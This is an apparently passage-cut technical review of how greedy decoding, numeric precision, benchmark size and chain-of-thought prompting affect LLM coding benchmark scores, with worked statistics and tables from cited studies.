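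Experiments in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) support this account. Repeated greedy runs gave identical outputs when the hardware, batch size and number format stayed the same. Switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, changed the small model TinyLlama's output on 59 of 100 mathematics prompts.

A tiny change in the scores changes which token greedy decoding chooses only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Rounding can also create exact ties. In 30 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging outputs, the top two tokens had exactly the same BF16 score where the outputs diverged.

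Once one token differs between runs, the model computes every later probability from different text. If `return` and `count` were almost equally likely as the first token in the body of `count_vowels`, the model might write a one-line solution in one run and a loop with a counter in the next. Both could be correct, or one could contain a mistake in a step that the other doesn't need.

### How much the probabilities move

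Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the changes in token probabilities directly. They ran ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 50 times each alongside other randomly chosen questions. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of accelerator, with batch sizes from 2 to 16. They compared the probabilities up to where the texts first differed.

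For about 90% of the tokens examined, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. This is weak evidence of stability, because the tokens examined were the ten most likely at each step, and most of those had probabilities near zero. Tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more, and roughly 1% of all the tokens examined varied by as much as 5%.

Token scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities makes the same variation change a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by d, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A small change δ in d changes p by about p(1−p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

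The size of the variation was also similar across models, including four versions of Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability because some have more uncertain tokens or write longer answers. Under greedy decoding, uncertainty matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied, since a token with a probability of 0.8 can shift by several percentage points and still be the most likely. Their prompts contained no programming tasks. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, which should make near-ties rarer, but the uncertain ones often determine which approach the program takes.

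### What this does to coding scores

Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives their results for the medium-difficulty problems of LiveCodeBench, in BF16 and in the more precise 32-bit format FP32. A task counts as differing if its 12 outputs were not all identical.

| Model | Tasks differing, BF16 | Standard deviation of score, BF16 | Tasks differing, FP32 | Standard deviation of score, FP32 |
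|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% | 2.3 | 20% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 2.1 | 23% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 1.4 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 0.7 | 3% | 0.4 |

In BF16, almost every task had at least two different outputs, which first differed after about 50 tokens on average. The scores varied far less because many of the different outputs received the same verdict. The first two models are reasoning models, and a near-tie has more chances to occur in their long traces.

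Du and colleagues found the same contrast on HumanEval, where 73.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs differed between BF16 and FP16 but only four of the 164 tasks changed between pass and fail. The total score can also stay nearly the same when more results change. On 100 GSM8K problems, the same model scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, although nine problems were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16.

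The studies disagree about how batch size affects variation, but they tested different changes. Fu and colleagues found more variation in large batches when they kept the hardware fixed and changed the other prompts in the batch. Yuan and colleagues changed the GPUs while keeping the batch size fixed, and found slightly more variation in small batches. An evaluator can't determine a safe batch size from either result.

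Evaluators who need identical outputs can compute in FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, using 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab published code intended to give the same result at any batch size. Users of a commercial model usually can't apply any of these methods, because the provider controls the server.

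### The noise from having few tasks

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are a random selection from a large population of similar tasks, and the model passes a share p of them. With N tasks, the standard error of the score, meaning its typical distance from the score on the whole population, is

SE = √(p(1−p) / N)

For a score of 80% on 164 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 74% to 86%. One task is worth 0.6 points, so a lead of two or three tasks is well below one standard error. BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks, has a standard error of 1.2 points at the same score.

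This standard error already includes the luck of sampling one program per task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts. If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities, then

p(1−p) = average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right comes from sampling, and the second from differences in difficulty between tasks. Averaging K runs divides the first term by K but does not change the second, because every run uses the same tasks.

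Take a model that always solves 60% of tasks and solves the other 40% half the time, for an average of 80%. The sampling term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The task term is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Together they make 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2. On 164 tasks, the standard errors in points are:

| Runs averaged | From sampling | From the choice of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
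| 10 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Ten runs remove most of the noise that repetition can remove, and ninety more make almost no difference. Only adding tasks can reduce the remaining 1.9 points of noise. An evaluator who cares only about these 164 tasks can ignore that remaining noise, but people usually read a HumanEval score as evidence about programming in general.

The formula also gives some reason to doubt the widest spreads that Song and colleagues report. If each task's outcome were an independent draw, the standard deviation between runs could not exceed √(p(1−p)/N). For Yi-1.5-9B, which averaged 36.4%, that limit is 3.8 points, but they report 4.9. Some factor shared by many tasks within a run probably also varied between runs, so evaluators who draw every program independently should expect a smaller spread.

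### Testing a difference on the same tasks

Evaluators mostly want to know whether one model or prompt beats another. If two scores near 80% are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of 3.1 × √2 = 4.4 points, and a difference must reach almost 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. A paired comparison is more precise because it runs both settings on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where the outcomes differ, which removes the noise from tasks that are easy or hard for both.

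The exact McNemar test turns those differing tasks into a p-value. Let b be the number of tasks that the new setting gains and c the number it loses. If neither setting is better, each of the n = b + c differing tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

p-value = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

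where m is the smaller of b and c. If b and c are equal, the p-value is 1.

Suppose a new prompt gains 12 tasks out of 164 and loses 4, for a net gain of 8 tasks, or 4.9 points. If the prompt had no real advantage, each of the 16 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 contain four heads or fewer. The p-value is 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. A common approximation based on the bell curve gives 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the exact calculation is safer when so few tasks differ.

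The p-value for a net gain depends on how many problems were gained and how many were lost. Eight gains and no losses make 4.9 points, with a p-value of 0.008, while 30 gains and 22 losses make the same 4.9 points with a p-value of about 0.33. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two total scores.

In Du and colleagues' HumanEval comparison, four tasks had different results in FP16 and BF16, and all four passed in FP16 and failed in BF16. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. It would take at least six such tasks to get below 0.05.

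Pairing, which compares two models task by task, works best with repeated sampling. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant with unpaired single runs and 8 points with paired ones. The estimate falls to 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many samples per task and pairs the averages.

### What greedy decoding buys

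Greedy decoding removes most of the variation between runs, which helps a developer see which tasks' results change when a prompt changes. It doesn't make the score a more precise estimate of the model's ability. A greedy score of 80% on 164 tasks has a standard error of 3.1 points, the same as a single sampled run with that score. Greedy decoding turns each task's pass rate into 0 or 1, so the sampling term disappears but the task term rises from 0.06 to 0.16 in the example above. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of tasks at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

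Repeating a greedy run can't reduce that total, but averaging ten sampled runs in the example reduces it to 2.1 points. The greedy score also doesn't show how reliable the model is. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks can get the same greedy score as one that always solves 60% and has an even chance on the rest, even though a programmer who asked the second model for the same program twice might get a working one only once.

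## What chain-of-thought prompts do to coding scores

Chain-of-thought prompting has helped far less with programming than with school mathematics. In the broadest comparison below, the plain "think step by step" prompt lowered scores about twice as often as it raised them. Some of the bigger gains that papers report for code come from outside help, such as examples in the prompt or a plan that a stronger model wrote, rather than from the model's own reasoning.

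### Four kinds of prompt

The `count_vowels` task shows how the main kinds of chain-of-thought prompt differ. The simplest, "Let's think step by step", doesn't specify what form the reasoning should take, so the model may write two sentences about capital letters, write a long numbered list, or start on the code immediately.

A second kind shows the model worked examples, each with a task, some reasoning and a program. It ends at the point where the model should start to reason:

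```text
Task: Return the largest number in a list, or None if the list is empty.
Reasoning: An empty list has no largest number, so check for that first.
Otherwise the built-in function max gives the answer.
Program:
def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers) if numbers else None

Task: [signature and docstring of count_vowels]
Reasoning:
```

Self-planning splits the work into two stages. The model first writes a short plan, usually after seeing a few examples of plans, and then writes code that follows it. For the vowel task the plan might be:

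```text
1. Convert the text to lower case.
2. Go through the characters and count the vowels.
3. Return the count.
```

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, proposed a stricter format. The plan names the program's input and output and then uses only sequences, branches and loops, the three structures from which any program can be built:

```text
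Input: text: str
Output: count: int
1: set count to 0
2: for each character ch in text:
3:     if the lower-case form of ch is a, e, i, o or u:
4:         add 1 to count
5: return count
```

They argue that this format is clearer than an ordinary numbered plan, which can leave the scope of a loop unclear. In their example, one step is "Iterate through the list of lists" and another, two steps later, is "Iterate through the list". The numbering doesn't show which of the following steps belong inside which loop, whereas indentation does. After the model writes its structured plan, it receives a second prompt containing the plan, a warning that the plan may contain errors, and a request for the code.

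Li and colleagues tested structured chain-of-thought prompting on ChatGPT and Codex, with three examples in each prompt. Ordinary chain of thought added only 0.82 percentage points to ChatGPT's pass@1 on HumanEval. The structured version beat ordinary chain of thought by up to 13.79% on HumanEval, 12.31% on MBPP and 6.63% on MBCPP, a C++ benchmark.

These percentages are probably relative. *CodeCoT* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) lists the structured method's HumanEval score as 60.6%. If the 13.79% gain is relative, ordinary chain of thought would have scored 53.3%, about 7 percentage points lower.

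The same table in *CodeCoT* gives ChatGPT 57.3% with no examples and 67.7% with examples that contain no reasoning. The second figure is 7 points higher than the structured method's score. ChatGPT changed during 2023 and each group wrote its own prompts, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank the methods. The scores still show why a control with examples but no reasoning is needed, since a prompt with both may beat a direct prompt because of the examples alone.

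### How reasoning can help or harm

Reasoning before coding helps when the model settles on a sound approach and notes the edge cases, but a mistake in those notes carries over into the code. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, give an example in which a program has to find the smallest number of products whose prices add up to exactly n dollars. With a direct prompt, the model wrote a correct program that considered all the combinations. When it reasoned first, the fourth step of its plan was to keep subtracting prices from the total, and the code did that. If the prices are 1, 3 and 4 dollars and the total is 6, subtracting the highest possible price each time gives three products (4 + 1 + 1), but two are enough (3 + 3).

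Reasoning also makes the reply longer and less uniform. The model can reach its output limit before it finishes the program, or put a rough draft in a code block that the extraction script picks up instead of the final answer.

Huang, Bu and colleagues argue that code written after reasoning tends to have the right logic but often won't run because of syntax errors, so chain of thought scores lower than a direct prompt. In their table of ChatGPT's failures with chain of thought, "SyntaxError" accounts for 36% on HumanEval and 33% on MBPP. However, they put every failure other than a failed assertion under that label, which would include a program with valid syntax that is missing an import or reads past the end of a list. The table also has no row for a direct prompt, so it can't show that reasoning made such errors more common.

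Real syntax errors are rare in a later study that counts them separately from other crashes. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, collected 7,072 programs from GPT-4o in each of three runs. On average, 2,051 programs per run failed with errors during execution, and 27 had invalid syntax.

*CodeCoT* tested its components separately, and the result went against its premise. Adding reasoning to a prompt with examples raised ChatGPT's score from 67.7% to 69.5% on HumanEval, a gain of three tasks, and from 65.8% to 67.7% on MBPP. The full method reached 79.3% and 89.5%, but the model also wrote tests, ran its program against them and revised it up to five times, so those scores measure several attempts with feedback. Reasoning did seem to help the model write the tests. The benchmark's own solution passed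 them on 67.1% of HumanEval tasks when the prompt asked for reasoning, and on 47.0% when it didn't.

### Six models on six benchmarks

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers six models and five types of prompt on HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and three less familiar Python benchmarks. Of those three, MHPP has 210 handwritten problems that are harder than HumanEval's, OpenEval has 178 that call for several steps of reasoning, and CodeHarmony has 153 that language models generated from open-source code. The paper doesn't state a temperature.

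This table shows each model's score with a direct prompt and with "Let's think step by step". The model works alone in both conditions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 18.2 → 14.9 | 16.2 → 19.6 | 29.7 → 31.1 | 31.8 → 14.2 | 31.8 → 14.2 | 29.1 → 31.1 |
| CodeHarmony | 60.1 → 57.5 | 70.6 → 69.9 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 68.0 → 68.6 | 69.9 → 69.3 | 68.0 → 62.1 |
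| HumanEval | 78.0 → 78.7 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 89.6 → 88.4 | 92.1 → 86.0 | 93.9 → 86.0 | 95.7 → 96.3 |
| MBPP | 57.2 → 50.6 | 52.8 → 51.0 | 57.0 → 56.4 | 53.2 → 57.8 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 58.0 → 55.6 |
| MHPP | 8.6 → 21.9 | 23.8 → 25.7 | 47.6 → 46.2 | 45.2 → 39.0 | 51.4 → 46.2 | 57.1 → 61.4 |
| OpenEval | 39.3 → 44.4 | 42.7 → 44.4 | 49.4 → 41.6 | 51.1 → 48.3 | 51.7 → 50.0 | 51.1 → 48.3 |
| Average | 43.6 → 44.7 | 45.7 → 46.5 | 56.8 → 55.1 | 56.9 → 52.3 | 60.0 → 54.3 | 59.8 → 59.1 |

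The step-by-step prompt gave a higher score in 12 of the 36 comparisons and a lower one in 23, with one tie.

The averages in the last row are recalculated from the rows above. Jin and colleagues print the same numbers but appear to have swapped the direct and step-by-step averages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5. In their printed averages, the step-by-step prompt lowers the scores of all six models. In the recalculated averages, it raises the scores of the two weakest models by about a point and lowers those of the other four by 0.7 to 5.7 points. The average across all six models falls from 53.8% to 52.0%.

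The drop for Qwen3-Coder-480B on HumanEval is probably not due to chance. The model solved 154 tasks with the direct prompt and 141 with the step-by-step prompt. The paper doesn't report which tasks changed, but the direct prompt left only ten unsolved, so the step-by-step prompt can have gained at most ten. If it gained all ten, it lost 23 that the direct prompt had solved. The exact McNemar test gives that split a p-value of 0.035, and the p-value would be smaller with fewer gains.

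The BigCodeBench row needs a correction because its scores appear to come from BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 tasks. Jin and colleagues describe the benchmark as having about 1,140 tasks, but all their scores on it are multiples of 1/148. For example, 18.24% is 27 of 148 tasks, and no whole number out of 1,140 rounds to it. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) also gives the same 7B model 18.2% on the hard subset, compared with 41.0% on the full set.

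On those 148 tasks, both Qwen3 models fell from 47 solved to 21. No other model lost more than five, and three gained. Oddly, the two Qwen3 models have identical scores under both prompts despite their very different sizes, and they also share a step-by-step score of 86.0% on HumanEval. This could be coincidence, a copying error, or a common fault such as a script that mishandles the format of Qwen3's reasoned replies. Jin and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and blame false steps in the models' reasoning, but they don't report how often these occurred. The two Qwen3 drops on BigCodeBench make up more than half of the study's average loss. Over the other 34 comparisons, the step-by-step prompt lowers scores by an average of only 0.9 points.

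The largest gain also looks doubtful as evidence about reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 18 to 46 solved tasks on MHPP, far more than chance would explain. But its direct score of 8.6% is strangely low, since Zhu and colleagues report 32.9% on the same benchmark for the base version of this model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The two groups used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, something other than the difficulty of the problems probably held the direct score down, and the longer prompt may have partly fixed it. On the other benchmarks, the step-by-step prompt lowers this model's average score by 1.4 points.

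### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

The other three conditions look much more favourable to chain of thought. These are the averages over the same six benchmarks, again recalculated from the individual scores:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-planning | Structured | Long reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
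| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

In the last three columns, however, a different model wrote the reasoning for the model under test. GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans, including those labelled self-planning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long traces. The scores in these columns therefore depend on both the model that wrote the reasoning and the model under test.

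GPT-3.5's HumanEval score rises from 68.3% with a direct prompt to 95.7% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same score GPT-5 gets with a direct prompt. GPT-3.5 may have done little more than turn a finished solution into Python, because a structured plan is already close to a program and a trace of 2,000 to 7,000 tokens may contain a draft of one. The gap between the best and worst models also shrinks from 16 points with direct prompts to 8 points with DeepSeek-R1's traces (last column), as one would expect if all six models draw on the same reasoning.

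Separating the two models' contributions would also require the scores of GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 working alone, which the study doesn't include. One of its experiments keeps the plan format the same but changes which model writes the plans. On HumanEval-XL, a version of HumanEval in 12 programming languages, the six models averaged 71.9% with direct prompts, 76.7% with structured plans from GPT-5-Mini, and 69.2% with structured plans from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. These averages are approximate because the table seems to count some languages twice, but GPT-5-Mini's plans led to higher scores in every row. Its plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens compared with 150, so part of the advantage may come from the extra detail.

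GPT-5 scored slightly lower on HumanEval-XL with GPT-5-Mini's plans, at 84.1% against 85.5%. A weaker model's plan may give a stronger model little useful information, and it can still lead to errors.

Pairing a cheap model with a strong planner may be a sensible way to build a product, but it doesn't test whether a model writes better code after reasoning for itself. Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of planning by having DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B write its own plans. Compared with a direct prompt, the model solved ten more tasks on HumanEval (54.2%, up from 48.1%) but nine fewer on the harder MHPP (19.0%, down from 23.3%). Its plans apparently helped with problems it could plan correctly and hurt on the others.

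### Small models and short output budgets

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, a paper from a student workshop at the 2026 ACL conference, studied models small enough to run on a laptop. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and later added larger Qwen models. Their chain-of-thought prompt was a code comment, "Think step by step before implementing". They used greedy decoding and an output budget of 512 tokens, and tested each difference with an approximate version of McNemar's test. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

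| Model | Benchmark | Direct | Step by step | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval | 64.6 | 49.4 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP | 50.2 | 46.6 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 14.4 | 11.8 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 84.1 | 83.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | HumanEval | 84.1 | 86.6 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 67.7 | 65.9 | 0.51 |
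| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | MBPP | 46.4 | 45.4 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | LiveCodeBench | 7.9 | 6.6 | 0.27 |

The comment reduced the number of HumanEval tasks the smallest Qwen model solved from 106 to 81. It also lengthened the model's average reply from 227 to 339 tokens, and the number of replies that hit the output limit before completing a code block rose from 2 to 15. These truncated replies all failed. At its usual success rate, the model would have solved about nine of the 13 additional tasks with truncated replies, so truncation explains roughly a third of the loss. The rest came from replies that fitted within the limit, whose pass rate dropped from 66.7% to 52.3%.

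Other requests to think first did less harm. On a held-out half of the HumanEval tasks, the same model scored 47.6% with no comment, 34.1% with "Think step by step before implementing", and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding". That half has only 82 tasks, so each score has a standard error of more than 5 points, but the gap of nearly 15 points between two such similar instructions suggests that the wording matters for a model of this size.

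DeepSeek-Coder's results provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps or hurts coding scores. The chain-of-thought comment lengthened its HumanEval replies by an average of two tokens, so the model apparently didn't follow it. The label "chain of thought" in a results table would therefore be accurate for the prompt but not for the output.

For the base Qwen models, Ghoshal and colleagues report large gains on HumanEval from chain of thought: from 9.8% to 23.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 17.7% to 34.1% at 7 billion, and from 15.9% to 44.5% at 14 billion. They conclude that instruction tuning reverses the effect of chain of thought in small Qwen models. This is hard to accept as a finding about reasoning because the starting scores are so low. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives the same three base models 43.9%, 61.6% and 64.0%, so even the improved scores are about 20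 points or more below what the models can do.

More likely, the set-up didn't suit base models. With the direct prompt, 48% of the smallest base model's replies reached the length limit without a complete code block. Adding the comment about thinking reduced that to 38% and made the replies shorter. On the 82 test tasks, that comment raised the model's score from 4.9% to 15.9%, but a comment that said only "Use type hints throughout" raised it to 22.0%. Almost any comment seems to have helped the model produce a usable program.

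### Reasoning only where the model is unsure

If reasoning helps at some points and hurts at others, a model might do better by reasoning only when it needs to. Zhu and colleagues built a method called UnCert-CoT on this idea. It relies on the earlier finding in *Hot or Cold?* that the start of a line is often the hardest part of a program to predict.

Before each new line, the method measures the model's uncertainty about the first token after the indentation. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the model writes the line. Otherwise, it produces five candidates, each with a comment that explains the next step, followed by a line of code, and the method keeps the one in which the model was most confident.

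There are two versions of the measure. One subtracts the gap between the two highest token probabilities from 1. For the choice between `return`, `count` and `vowels` with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8. The other uses entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens:

U = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V) / log V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing by log V keeps U between 0 and 1. For the same three tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, U is 1.03/10.37, or about 0.10. The entropy version worked best with thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3, so it would let this choice pass without any reasoning. To reach 0.2, the model would have to be torn between about eight equally likely tokens. The gap version worked with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7 and would stop to reason here.

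For the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the scores were:

| Method | HumanEval | MHPP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.1 | 23.3 |
| Step by step | 40.8 | 16.2 |
| Step by step, most confident of several samples | 33.5 | 14.8 |
| Self-planning | 54.2 | 19.0 |
| UnCert-CoT, entropy | 55.5 | 26.2 |
| UnCert-CoT, probability gap | 56.1 | 25.7 |

Selective reasoning scored highest on both benchmarks and, unlike self-planning, didn't lower the score on the harder one. But its advantage was small. The paper's headline gains of 3.5% on HumanEval and 6.1% on MHPP are relative, and each amounts to three tasks. The HumanEval gain is over self-planning. The MHPP gain is over a direct score of 24.7%, but another table in the same paper gives 23.3%, three tasks lower, for what appears to be the same condition.

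Among the other models, CodeLlama-13B gained up to eight HumanEval tasks, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained one. When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold below 0.1, so that the model reasoned before far more lines, it did worse than with no reasoning. This supports their view that unnecessary reasoning causes errors. However, they tried the thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains, so the best settings might do less well on new tasks. Choosing among five candidates also contributed to the gains. With a single line of reasoning at each uncertain point, the HumanEval scores fell to between 52% and 53%, and the MHPP scores to between 23% and 24%, about the same as with a direct prompt.

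### Which tasks and models gain

Jin and colleagues' results give only weak support to the plausible idea that step-by-step prompts help more on harder problems. MHPP, which is harder than HumanEval, is the only benchmark where the prompt raised the six models' average, and the gain was 1.1 points. That gain depends on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's suspicious jump, and three of the other five models scored lower. GPT-5 gained 4.3 points on MHPP but lost 5.9 on CodeHarmony. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 7 points on both MHPP and HumanEval.

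Chain-of-thought prompts do not reliably help weaker models and hurt stronger ones. The Python averages in Jin and colleagues' study suggest that pattern, but their results in 12 languages reverse much of it. Across those languages, the step-by-step prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average from 64.2% to 62.0% and raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's from 77.4% to 79.6%. The average over all six models rose from 71.4% to 71.9%. The scores for individual languages are all multiples of 1.25 points, so they are based on about 80 tasks per language, not the 164 that the paper states.

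Khojah and colleagues took 221 tasks from 43 real Python projects, whose functions often depend on other code. They wrote 32 versions of each prompt, one for each combination of five additions: a request to think step by step, a description of the model as a careful developer, the function's signature, a list of available packages, and two example inputs with their outputs. They ran GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-Small three times on every version at a temperature of 0.2.

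GPT-4o's 32 scores ranged from 47.1%, when the prompt added only a request to think step by step, to 57.5%, when it added the signature and the examples. Across all the combinations, asking for reasoning had no statistically significant effect on correctness in any of the three models, but adding the signature raised it in all three.

The failures help explain why. Without a signature, the models often misjudged how many arguments a function should take or in what order. Reasoning can't recover this information if the prompt leaves it out. HumanEval always supplies the signature and often some examples, so a direct HumanEval prompt already contains the information that helped most in this study.

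## How decoding and chain-of-thought prompts affect each other

When a model reasons before it writes a program, the decoding rule affects the reasoning as well as the code. A chain-of-thought prompt that helps under greedy decoding may therefore do nothing under sampling, or lower the score. In the few experiments that vary both settings on code, the prompt's effect does depend on the decoding rule, but it works better under greedy decoding in some and under sampling in others.

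### A sum over reasoning texts

Let C stand for the text a model writes before its program. For a given task and prompt, the chance that a sampled reply passes the tests is

P(pass) = Σ P(C) · P(pass | C)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write, P(C) is the probability of that text, and P(pass | C) is the chance that a program written after it passes. One of the possible texts is empty. A direct prompt usually puts most of the probability there, and a chain-of-thought prompt spreads it over many different texts.

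This sum has too many terms to calculate for a real model. Sampling replies gives an estimate of it, because each reply contains a newly sampled C. Greedy decoding follows only one C, so its result doesn't reflect what the others would have led to.

Suppose a model has three possible plans for a task, and treat the choice between them as one step:

| Plan | Probability | Chance of passing | Product |
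|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |

Sampling passes with probability 0.595, the sum of the last column. Greedy decoding always takes the first plan and passes with probability 0.2. Greedy code either passes or fails a given task, so 0.2 is the share of passes over many tasks like this one. The two good plans have a combined probability of 0.60, but neither is the most likely plan.

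If the first two plans in the example swapped their chances of passing, greedy decoding would do better, passing with probability 0.9 compared with 0.63 for sampling. The better method therefore depends on whether the model's most likely line of reasoning is also a good one, which can vary by task and prompt.

### Does a longer output depend more on the decoder?

Greedy and sampled pass@1 on a task can differ by at most 1 − q, where q is the probability that sampling reproduces the greedy output. Chain-of-thought prompts make the output longer, which lowers q. If sampling matches the greedy choice 99% of the time at each token, q is 0.37 for a 100-token program and 0.007 when 400 tokens of reasoning come before the same program. The largest possible gap therefore rises from 63 percentage points to more than 99.

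Most departures from the greedy text are harmless. For example, writing "to begin with" instead of "first" leads to the same program. But a few matter, such as a token that causes the reasoning for `count_vowels` to overlook capital letters before the code begins. This is a reason to expect chain-of-thought answers to be more sensitive to the choice of decoder.

However, a written plan can make the code that follows easier to predict. If the plan includes a counter, for example, the token `count` becomes an easy prediction. Reasoning may therefore move the uncertain choices earlier without adding to their number.

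*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) supports the first argument. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for five programs for each CodeContests problem. At temperature 0, the longest token sequence shared by two programs for the same problem covered 61% of the program on average. When the prompt asked for chain-of-thought steps first, that fell to 38%. The programs also gave the same test outputs less often with chain-of-thought (28%) than without it (37%). However, by one measure, their syntax trees were more similar with chain-of-thought (0.71) than without it (0.41). At temperature 1, the shared sequences covered 22% or 23% of the program with either prompt.

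Longer reasoning barely changed how often greedy outputs diverged between the number formats BF16 and FP16 in an experiment by Du and colleagues, who had expected more divergence. Outputs averaged 170 tokens on GSM8K and 438 to 606 on a harder mathematics benchmark, but the divergence rate differed by no more than three percentage points between the two benchmarks in either of two small models. This is only indirect evidence, because rounding disturbs a model much less than sampling does, but it fits the view that the number of close decisions matters more than the number of tokens.

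### Prompt papers use different decoders

Papers that propose new chain-of-thought prompts for code report gains under quite different decoding rules. Li and colleagues, who introduced structured plans, averaged over 20 samples per task. *Chain of Grounded Objectives* (Yeo, Hwang and Ma, 2025), which has the model list what the program must achieve before writing the code, used greedy decoding throughout. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) rewrites each task as a short story before the model solves it.

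| Method | Decoding of the reasoning or story | Decoding of the code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought, Li and colleagues | T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | The same | Average of 20 samples |
| Structured chain of thought, Li and colleagues | T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | T = 0 | Average of 20 samples |
| Grounded objectives, Yeo and colleagues | Greedy | Greedy | Average of 10 greedy runs |
| Stories, Jang and colleagues | T = 1.0 | T = 0.2 | Pass@10 |

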